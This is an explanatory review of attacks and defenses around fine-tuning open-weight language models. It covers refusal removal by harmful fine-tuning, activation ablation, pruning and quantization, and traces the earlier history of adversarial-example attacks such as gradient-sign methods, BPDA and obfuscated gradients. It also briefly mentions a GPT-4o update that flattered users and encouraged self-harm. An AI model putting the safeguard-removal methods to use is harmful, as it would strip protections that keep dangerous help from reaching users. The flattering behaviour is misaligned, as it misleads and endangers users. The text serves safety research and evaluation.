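# Attacks and defenses in the fine-tuning of open-weight models: how the race has gone and whether it can settle

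## What does it mean to attack or defend a model whose weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known language models of this kind. Before release, developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests. But anyone who has the parameters can keep training the model, and a little more training can undo those refusals. Since 2022 researchers have proposed defenses meant to withstand further training, and other researchers have broken most of the ones they re-tested.

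The question matters more as the models improve. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Altered copies are also easy to find. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

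### Weights, training and refusals

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training sets the weights. The network predicts the next piece of a text, a formula scores how wrong the prediction was, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this score, called the loss.

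Pretraining is the first and most expensive round of training. It runs through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It works the same way as pretraining but uses different data and far fewer steps, so anyone with the weights can do it.

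Refusal training is one use of fine-tuning. Developers show the model examples of declined requests, then reward the responses that people prefer. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the industry's main safeguard. A safeguard is any property that developers train into a model to prevent misuse, which can include ignorance of dangerous material. Developers can leave such material out of the training data from the start (pretraining data filtering), or try to train specific knowledge out of a model that already has it (unlearning). All these safeguards depend on the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, and anyone who has a copy can change those weights.

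Changing them is also cheap. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. Suppose one layer's weights form a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning may alter every entry. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), whose product is the change:

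W = W₀ + BA, with r much smaller than d or k.

In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, d was as high as 12,288. A square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, while B and A with r = 4 have about 98,000 in total. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, so the saving across the whole model was even larger. The add-on took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for GPT-3, and training needed less than a third of the memory that full fine-tuning did. Customizing a large model therefore takes far less hardware than training it from scratch.

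People have good reasons to fine-tune open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting them to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, and point out that running a model on one's own machine keeps sensitive data away from third parties. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an essay from Thinking Machines, a company that publishes open-weight models, adds that the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. A defense that made a model untrainable would lose these benefits. Defenders need some training to fail and other training to work, which is harder to achieve because both kinds make small adjustments to the same numbers.

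### The kinds of tampering

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "model tampering" to mean modifying a model's weights or its internal activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the model processes an input. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals, are not tampering because they leave the model unchanged.

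Harmful fine-tuning is the most direct kind of attack. The attacker trains the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, or on texts about a subject that the developer tried to remove. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally, when a developer adapts the model to some innocent purpose. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls this accidental tampering. Che and colleagues tested a version of it by fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text.

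Other kinds of tampering need no training run in the usual sense. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging the model with another one, and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision, which people mostly do to save memory). All three can impair safety. Someone running the model can also change its activations as it runs, for instance by canceling the component associated with refusal. Casper and colleagues observe that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning, so a paper that reports a tamper-resistant model has usually tested it against only some kinds of tampering.

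### Who moves when

The defender acts once, before release. After release, the attacker has the exact weights, can study them for as long as they like, and chooses the data, the training objective and the length of training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) build their analysis in *A Few Steps Further* on this asymmetry. If someone discovers a new attack a month after release, the developer can fix the next model but can't make anyone update the copies already downloaded.

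An attacker who fails loses little more than some computing time, because they can start again from the original file. If one attempt in twenty succeeded, and attempts were independent, forty attempts would give an 87 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Qi and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether an average user will remove a safeguard by accident from the question of whether any determined adversary can remove it on purpose. A defense that does well against accidental removal might be worthless against a deliberate attack.

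Companies that keep their weights private have other protections. They can screen prompts and answers with separate filters, watch for suspicious accounts and cut them off. With an open-weight model, the user can switch off any filter that came with the download, and no one monitors use centrally. The developer also can't take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. OpenAI reverted GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. A hosting site can delist a model, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep circulating. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this irreversible spread and the ease of removing safeguards as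 grounds for treating open-weight misuse as a shared international interest.

Since the attacker moves second, a fair test of a defense has to let the attacker respond to it. Such a response is called an adaptive attack. The term comes from earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person may see no difference but a model misclassifies them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model, meaning the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. Off-the-shelf attacks are a poor substitute because, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains, they were tuned against older defenses and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength. *On Adaptive Attacks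 to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) goes further and argues that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each one has to be carefully tuned to its defense. It is reasonable to assume that an attacker on an open-weight model knows the defense this well, since the attacker has the defended model on disk and can often read the paper describing the defense.

A test must also fix the attack budget, which is the training steps, data, computing and attempts that the attacker is assumed to use. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of burglary safes. A TL-15 label certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for fifteen minutes. Tamper resistance is likewise a matter of how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard while keeping the model useful. The field has no agreed unit for that effort. Most papers count training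 steps, but Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They regard it as an open question whether good training examples are the scarcer resource for an attacker.

### Fine-tuning services

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer supplies the data, and sometimes the training procedure, while the company runs the training on its own machines and hosts the result. Thinking Machines, which sells a service of this kind called Tinker, places it between ordinary paid access and open weights, because users get much of the freedom to customize while the provider can still monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access.

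The distinction matters because papers on "harmful fine-tuning" may be about either situation. Hossain and colleagues sort defenses by when they act. Some harden the model before anyone else gets it, some intervene during the customer's training run, for example by mixing in safety examples, and some repair the model afterward. Only hardening in advance can help with open weights, because the other defenses have to be applied by whoever controls the training, and the attacker controls the training of a downloaded model.

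Fine-tuning services for closed models are vulnerable too. Attackers can disguise harmful training data so that it passes the provider's screening, and a customer's innocent fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals. But a provider who notices can change the screening the next day. The provider loses that advantage if the weights are leaked or stolen, because whoever has them can fine-tune the model as freely as an open-weight one.

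### What counts as a successful attack

An attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and remains capable. Heavy-handed tampering can stop a model from refusing but also leave it unable to give a coherent answer. To exclude such models, Hossain and colleagues ran a search of 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, then reported the most harmful result among trials where the model lost no more than 10 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The exact figure is a judgment call, but without some limit researchers would count broken models as dangerous.

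Zloczower and colleagues sort defenses by the same two conditions. L_h is the model's average loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and L_c is its loss on ordinary tasks. The attacker needs both to be low. *Anchoring* defenses are meant to keep L_h high however the attacker trains, so that the model never learns to comply. *Self-destruction* defenses let L_h fall but are meant to make L_c rise with it, so that the attacker gets a compliant model of little use.

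Let R(θ, B) be the set of models that an attacker can reach from released weights θ on a budget of at most B. A defense holds at budget B if no model in R(θ, B) is both harmful and capable. Raising B can add models to this set but never removes any. So a defense that fails at a small budget also fails at every larger one, but one that holds at a small budget may still fail when the attacker can spend more.

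### The two main measures

For compliance, many studies use the StrongREJECT score. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, devised it after finding that published jailbreaks often worked much less well than advertised. One earlier paper had claimed a 43 percent success rate against GPT-4 just from translating requests into Scots Gaelic; when Souly and colleagues tried it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden requests in six categories, and a language model grades each answer:

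score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and these ratings are rescaled to between 0 and 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Refusals and complete gibberish both get 0. On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, the grader's scores were 0.01 higher than the human ratings on average, whereas a simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48.

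For this score, Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. A high score after tampering therefore shows that the model has stopped refusing and still writes usable answers. It is weak evidence of whether the model could help experts do something they couldn't already do.

The usual test of a model's dangerous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so guessing scores 25 percent. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions; *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public dataset. Since publishing real weapons knowledge would defeat the purpose, the questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of the dangerous material. Che and colleagues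 found that an unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, got 70 percent of the biology questions right, and that eight unlearning methods lowered its score to between 24 and 32 percent before any attack.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks knowledge that a weapon-maker would need, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. A low score can also be misleading, since Qi and colleagues found that WMDP accuracy was sometimes uncorrelated with whether a model had truly lost certain categories of weapons knowledge, and that supposedly unlearned information often remained in the weights in forms that were easy to recover.

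## How did the earlier race over adversarial examples go?

A similar contest began earlier in image recognition, in 2013. Attackers there altered the input rather than the weights. But researchers usually assumed that the attacker has a complete copy of the network and can know how the defense works, which is also true of every open-weight model. They call this the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, or practice on a substitute network.

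### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. If x is the image, r the change, f the classifier and l the wrong label, the task is to

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

while keeping every pixel within the valid range. Solving this exactly is hard, but an approximate search succeeded on every image they tried. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labeled every altered image an ostrich.

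Random noise did far less damage than deliberately chosen changes. On handwritten digits, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (where 0 is black and 1 is white) made the network misclassify the digits every time. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the network still classified 51 percent of them correctly. Ordinary testing would therefore rarely turn up these failures without a deliberate search.

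The altered images also fooled some networks they weren't made for, including networks trained on different data. Among six small digit classifiers, between 2 and 87 percent of the images made for one also fooled another. An attacker without a copy of the target network could therefore make images using a substitute and hope they also fooled the target.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, cite both Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio and colleagues for the idea. Biggio's group published attacks of this kind in 2013. The paper traces the wider study of deliberately misleading inputs back to 2004.

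### One step along the gradient

The original search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the network's loss, θ its weights, x the image and y the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change in brightness would raise the loss, and how steeply. The method uses only the direction, changing every pixel by the same small amount ε. Adding these changes, η, to x gives the adversarial example.

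A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter so much. Suppose it distinguishes 7s from 3s in images of 784 pixels by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total means 7 and a negative one means 3. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and one image scores +2, which a standard logistic model would convert to an 88 percent chance of a 7. The attacker shifts each pixel by 0.1, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. (This assumes that no pixel is already too dark or too bright to shift.) Each shift lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but 784 of them lower it by 3.92. The score is now −1.92, which corresponds to an 87 percent chance of a 3. If the attacker had chosen each direction at random, most of the shifts would have canceled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.005 ×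 √784 = 0.14.

In general the score moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels, so with more pixels a smaller ε is enough. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a real linear classifier for 3s and 7s, with ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. They also changed how GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs, classified an image, using an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

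One explanation was that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear classifiers. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks bend more along the fast gradient sign direction than along random directions, whereas the linear explanation requires them to be nearly straight there. The attack still worked, so attackers didn't need the right explanation of the weakness to exploit it. Defenders who designed around the wrong explanation could waste their effort, and at least one group did.

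Stronger attacks soon followed. Most take many small steps instead of one, recompute the gradient after each step, and pull the image back whenever the total change exceeds ε. Nearly everything afterward depended on whether a defense could really stop this kind of search.

### Distillation and detection

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, describe the race as alternating rounds of attack and defense. Defensive distillation was among the strongest early defenses. The defender trains one network, then trains a second using the first network's output probabilities as labels. The second network seemed highly resistant to the attacks of the time.

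Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, showed in 2016 that distillation could be defeated. Distillation pushes the network's raw class scores, or logits, very far apart. Tramèr and colleagues later saw the same effect in another defense, where the top logit was near 0 and the rest were near −200. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and rescales the results. But e⁻²⁰⁰ is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working at standard precision rounds to zero. The loss then looks flat, so an attack that relies on the gradient fails. The attacker can fix this by dividing the logits by a large constant. Dividing by 100, for example, turns 0 and −200 into 0 and −2, which give usable probabilities. The network's answer stays the same because the order of the logits doesn't change. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner also published a stronger general attack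 with a different objective, which defeated distillation as well.

Other defenders tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they tested in 2017, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses tested adaptively, meaning against attackers who knew about them, at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020.

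A detector from 2019 illustrates the usual mistake of relying on features of existing attacks that new attacks could avoid. It added random noise to an image and raised an alarm if the logits shifted more than they would for a normal image. Standard attacks set it off because they produce images that are either unusually close to the boundary between two classes or classified with unusually high confidence. The original paper reported that it caught 71 percent of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then altered each image until its logits matched those of a normal image from another class, even with the noise added, and the detector caught none of these altered images.

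### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 defenders routinely tested against many-step attacks, and several new defenses appeared to hold. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on what the paper called obfuscated gradients. The researchers circumvented six of these completely and the seventh partially, under the same limits on the attacker that the original papers had set.

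A defense obfuscates gradients when its design keeps an attacker from computing a useful direction in which to change the input. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* that such a network scores better on tests because the attacker has trouble finding a change that works, although such changes still exist.

Thermometer encoding was one of the seven. Its designers accepted the linear explanation of adversarial examples and set out to break the linearity. They replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. Small changes in brightness therefore usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero and ordinary gradient attacks stall. Combined with training on adversarial examples, the defense seemed to keep 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small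 color photographs, when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real encoding to get the network's answer, but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient. They call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps. The attack reduced accuracy to 30 percent on a network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training. A network with the same adversarial training but no encoding kept about 50 percent, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to attack. With the encoding alone, accuracy fell to zero.

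Some of the other defenses used randomness. One randomly resized each image and padded its edges, so that a gradient computed for one version was wrong for the next. Its developers said that an attack covering many more of the random choices would be "computationally impossible." Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of those choices, and accuracy dropped from 32.8 percent to zero. Other defenses passed the image through a long repeated computation meant to clean it up, which made the gradient shrink toward zero or grow uncontrollably as it was computed backward through the steps. For one of these, an approximate gradient again cut accuracy, from a reported 46 percent to 9 percent.

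Some of the original papers contained evidence that their own tests were flawed. An attacker with full access can do anything that an attacker without it can, so white-box attacks should never do worse than black-box ones. Yet the thermometer paper reported 80 percent accuracy against a white-box attack and 67 percent against examples generated using another network. The white-box attack must have been failing for some reason other than the network's strength. Athalye and colleagues list similar signs: one-step attacks that beat many-step ones, random guessing that finds adversarial examples the gradient search missed, and attacks that fail even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

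The two defenses in the set that did not obfuscate gradients both trained the network on adversarial examples, and Athalye's group could not reduce their claimed accuracy.

### The 2019 advice on testing

Carlini, Athalye and seven other researchers, several of whom had designed defenses themselves, turned these experiences into guidance in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They ask researchers to try hard to break their own defenses. Very often an attack fails because of a fixable mistake in how someone applied it. This is hard to accept for people who have spent months on a defense, because they are inclined to take a failed attack as good news.

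Several of their checks can catch such mistakes without any new theory. A tester can double the number of steps in the attack. If the success rate goes up, the first run stopped too early and its figure was too low. A tester can also plot accuracy against the size of the permitted change. If the attacker may move every pixel by half the brightness range, any image can become solid gray, so if a classifier still beats random guessing at that point, the attack is broken.

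The authors see little point in a defense that survives 100 attack steps but not 1,000, because few realistic attackers could run the first number and not the second. Athalye and colleagues had put it more strongly, arguing that a network that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes a second. In work on adversarial examples, the attacker's main limit is ε, the size of the change, and computing power is barely a constraint. The stated aim of tamper resistance, by contrast, is to make the attack take more effort. A tenfold increase in effort could therefore count as a success, though only if the resulting effort is large in absolute terms.

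Carlini and his coauthors also warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defense might pass every item and some of the strongest defenses of the time did not. They recommend independent re-testing even for papers that do everything on the list, and estimate that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. At that ratio, the lack of a published break is weak evidence that a defense works, since no one may have tried to break it.

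### Thirteen more defenses in 2020

Testing did improve. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen out of thirteen defenses picked from recent leading conferences, using only well-known techniques, even though nearly all the defenses came with an adaptive test by their own authors. Five of the results, all on CIFAR-10, show the range. "Accuracy" is the share of images the network still handled correctly under attack.

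| Defense | Problem with the original test | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Relied on attacks that the defense was built to confuse | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradient | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Attack stopped too early | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Averaged the results of failed attacks | about 57% | 44% |
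| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Attack pursued a partly irrelevant goal | 30% | 11% |

The k-Winners-Take-All defense was designed to obfuscate gradients, two years after Athalye's group described the problem. In each layer, the network keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image can change which units are active. This makes the loss change abruptly, and its slope at any one point is useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image and recovered the loss's overall trend.

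The defense based on error-correcting codes obfuscated its gradients by accident. It combined many small classifiers, and its program applied operations that should cancel out mathematically but lose precision on a real computer. The designers' accuracy curve showed nearly 40 percent accuracy with pixel changes of half the brightness range, which is impossible for a classifier under a working attack. They had nonetheless read the curve as evidence that the gradients were not hidden.

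The ensemble diversity defense would have failed the doubling check. The main attacks in its original evaluation ran for ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48 to 26 percent. It fell to 20 percent with 50 steps and to 10 percent with 250. Repeated attempts and a second type of attack reduced it to zero.

The asymmetrical training case is harder to blame on carelessness. This defense gives each class its own detector, which rejects images that don't belong to that class. Tramèr and colleagues thought the original evaluation had been done correctly and expected the defense to survive. But the attack used in that evaluation tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors when fooling one was enough, which wasted part of the permitted change to the image. Even a sincere and competent adaptive test can therefore give a robustness figure nearly three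 times too high.

The study does not give a failure rate for defenses in general, because Tramèr's group chose papers that illustrated different ideas. Their attacks also didn't reduce every defended model's accuracy to zero. A network using mixup inference, for example, did about as well under attack as the same network without it. The group allows that some of the underlying techniques may help. But the breaks are well supported, since the teams behind twelve of the thirteen papers replied and confirmed them.

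Tramèr and colleagues had another reason to doubt that anyone could automate such tests. For any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time, was run on four of the same thirteen defenses and only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

A few months later Qiu and colleagues proposed another defense based on hidden gradients, with "more advanced gradient obfuscation" in their paper's title. By their account, BPDA works because a defense that cleans up an image returns something close to the original, so the attacker can treat the cleaning step as if it did nothing. They therefore distorted images heavily and at random, in ways that left the network's answers mostly intact. They reported that an attack combining BPDA with averaging over the randomness succeeded less than 7 percent of the time,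 even after 10,000 rounds.

That result is real, but it covers only the simplest version of BPDA, in which the attacker pretends that the step does nothing. Athalye and colleagues had already described the general version, in which the attacker may use any smooth function that approximates the defense, and had used it against thermometer encoding. A low success rate for the simple version doesn't show how well an attacker could do with a better approximation. Qiu's group released their code and invited others to design adaptive attacks against it.

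## Did the race over adversarial examples settle?

The race over adversarial examples has partly settled. Adversarial training, a method from its early years, has been the leading defense since 2017, and most researchers now measure new defenses with the same set of attacks. But under those attacks, the top network on the main public leaderboard still misclassifies about a quarter of small photographs, and further gains now take a great deal of computing.

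### Training on the attack

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the network is still learning and trains it to label them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. S is the set of permitted changes, such as those that move no pixel by more than ε. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change δ in S that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even after that change. If a network has a loss of 0.1 on a photograph but 3 on the worst permitted version of it, the loss for that photograph counts as 3.

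No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the defender approximates it with an attack, and a weak attack gives a weak defense. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on examples from the one-step fast gradient sign method at larger values of ε, the networks learned to handle only the narrow set of changes that method produces and had no resistance to attacks with many steps. The researchers therefore used a seven-step attack when training on photographs. To test whether an attack with many steps gets near the worst case, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were very similar. That doesn't rule out a rare, much worse change, but it suggests that gradient attacks are unlikely to find one.

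On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3 percent of ordinary images correctly, and 45.8 percent when a 20-step attack could shift each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The same design with normal training reached 95.2 percent on ordinary images. They called the robustness "still far from satisfactory" and invited others to attack the network.

Adversarial training held up when many other defenses were broken. Most of those defenses had obfuscated their gradients, whereas adversarial training leaves the gradient intact and relies on it during training. An ordinary gradient attack therefore already gives a fairly accurate estimate of its robustness. The original claim was also modest, so later attacks had less room to lower it.

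### Guarantees from random noise

A network that withstands every known attack may still be fooled by a new one. Certified defenses avoid this by proving that no change to the input within some distance can alter the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) did this for networks large enough to handle ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 categories. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much.

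If the most common label has probability at least p_A, every other label has probability at most p_B, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer is constant within the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ = 0.5 and at least 90 percent of the noisy copies come out as "cat," which leaves at most 10 percent for any other label. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. This is a straight-line distance with brightness running from 0 to 1. The attacker could change a single pixel by 163 of its 255 levels, or a hundred pixels by 16 levels each, and the answer would still be "cat." Because the probabilities come from sampling, the guarantee carries a small chance of error, which the defender can set in advance.

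No later attack can break such a certificate, but the certificates cover only small changes to an image. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that was 67 percent accurate on unattacked images. At a radius of 3, they certified 12 percent, and accuracy on unattacked images fell to 44 percent. For comparison, a common limit in ImageNet tests allows every value in a 224-by-224 color image to shift by 4 levels, which is a distance of about 6.

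### One test for everyone

Until 2020 each team usually chose and tuned the attacks on its own defense. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) offered a fixed replacement, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are many-step gradient attacks that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that stays informative however far apart the network's logits are. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth searches at random without gradients, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. The defense fails on an image if any of the four succeeds.

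Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks that involve no randomness. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 points. The accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.04 to 44.04 percent.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They run the test themselves and ask for a public paper and the trained weights. They don't accept defenses that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimization on each image, because no standard test works reliably on these. So the agreement on testing came partly from leaving out the defenses that are hardest to test. They acknowledge that this could bias the ranking.

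They also ask outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which still change some results. An add-on called MeanSparse appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network from 73.71 to 75.28 percent. An attack using BPDA, the approximation trick from 2018, reduced it to 73.10 percent, slightly below the same network without the add-on. RobustBench records the same reversal on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories. Accuracy with the add-on fell from 44.78 to 42.25 percent, compared with 42.66 percent for the unmodified network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the uncorrected 75.28 percent as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

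### The record on CIFAR-10

The table tracks the best result on RobustBench when the attacker may shift each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels. Each network's score is the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced for it.

| Year | What the leading entry used | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Normal training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | Mądry's adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
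| 2019 | Extra unlabeled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images and a revised design | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

An April 2026 copy of the leaderboard has no entry newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 network as number one. There may be a better network that no one has submitted.

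As networks have become more robust, their accuracy on unaltered images has also risen, but it still trails that of normally trained networks. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with the best normal classifier, which gets 99.5 percent right, and found them 12 percentage points behind on average. The ten most robust were about 6 points behind. Part of the gap comes from older network designs, since the average gap was 7.6 points when the comparison was with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design.

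Human accuracy is harder to measure. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who trained the leading network of 2024, showed three members of their own team the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled it (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). Assuming that people would get all the other images right, they estimated human accuracy at 90.46 percent. They also judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their original subject, and that some plainly showed something else. Without those 727, the network scores 79.49 percent and people score 96.46 percent. The gap is about 17 points whether or not those images are included. The comparison somewhat favors people, since the attack was aimed at the network.

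More computing seems unlikely to close the gap. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks and found that the best robust accuracy grew as computing to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computing multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which would take a network from 60 to 61.4 percent. Their reproduction of a leading method reached 59.92 percent, compared with 63.58 in the original paper, so some published gains may depend on details that are easy to miss.

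Bartoldson and colleagues used computing power more efficiently by balancing network size against the amount of data. One of their networks beat the previous record-holder's design with less than a third of its parameters and the same training budget. Even so, their fitted curves level off near 90 percent. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their record network. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and a better algorithm would change it, but it makes scaling up the current method look hopeless.

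### Three meanings of "settled"

The race could count as settled if researchers agree on how to test a defense, if one method remains the best, or if the problem is solved.

Around 2020, researchers agreed on how to test defenses, at least those that fit RobustBench's rules. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks that the attack has run long enough, and variety of attacks. AutoAttack replaced each team's judgment of its own work, though the MeanSparse corrections show that a fixed test can still overstate a defense's robustness.

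The leading method has changed little since at least 2020. Croce and colleagues noted that year that the best entries were all improved variants of Mądry's adversarial training, and the 2024 leader still trains on a ten-step attack of the same kind. No one has solved the problem, even on a dataset of tiny photographs that researchers consider a toy benchmark.

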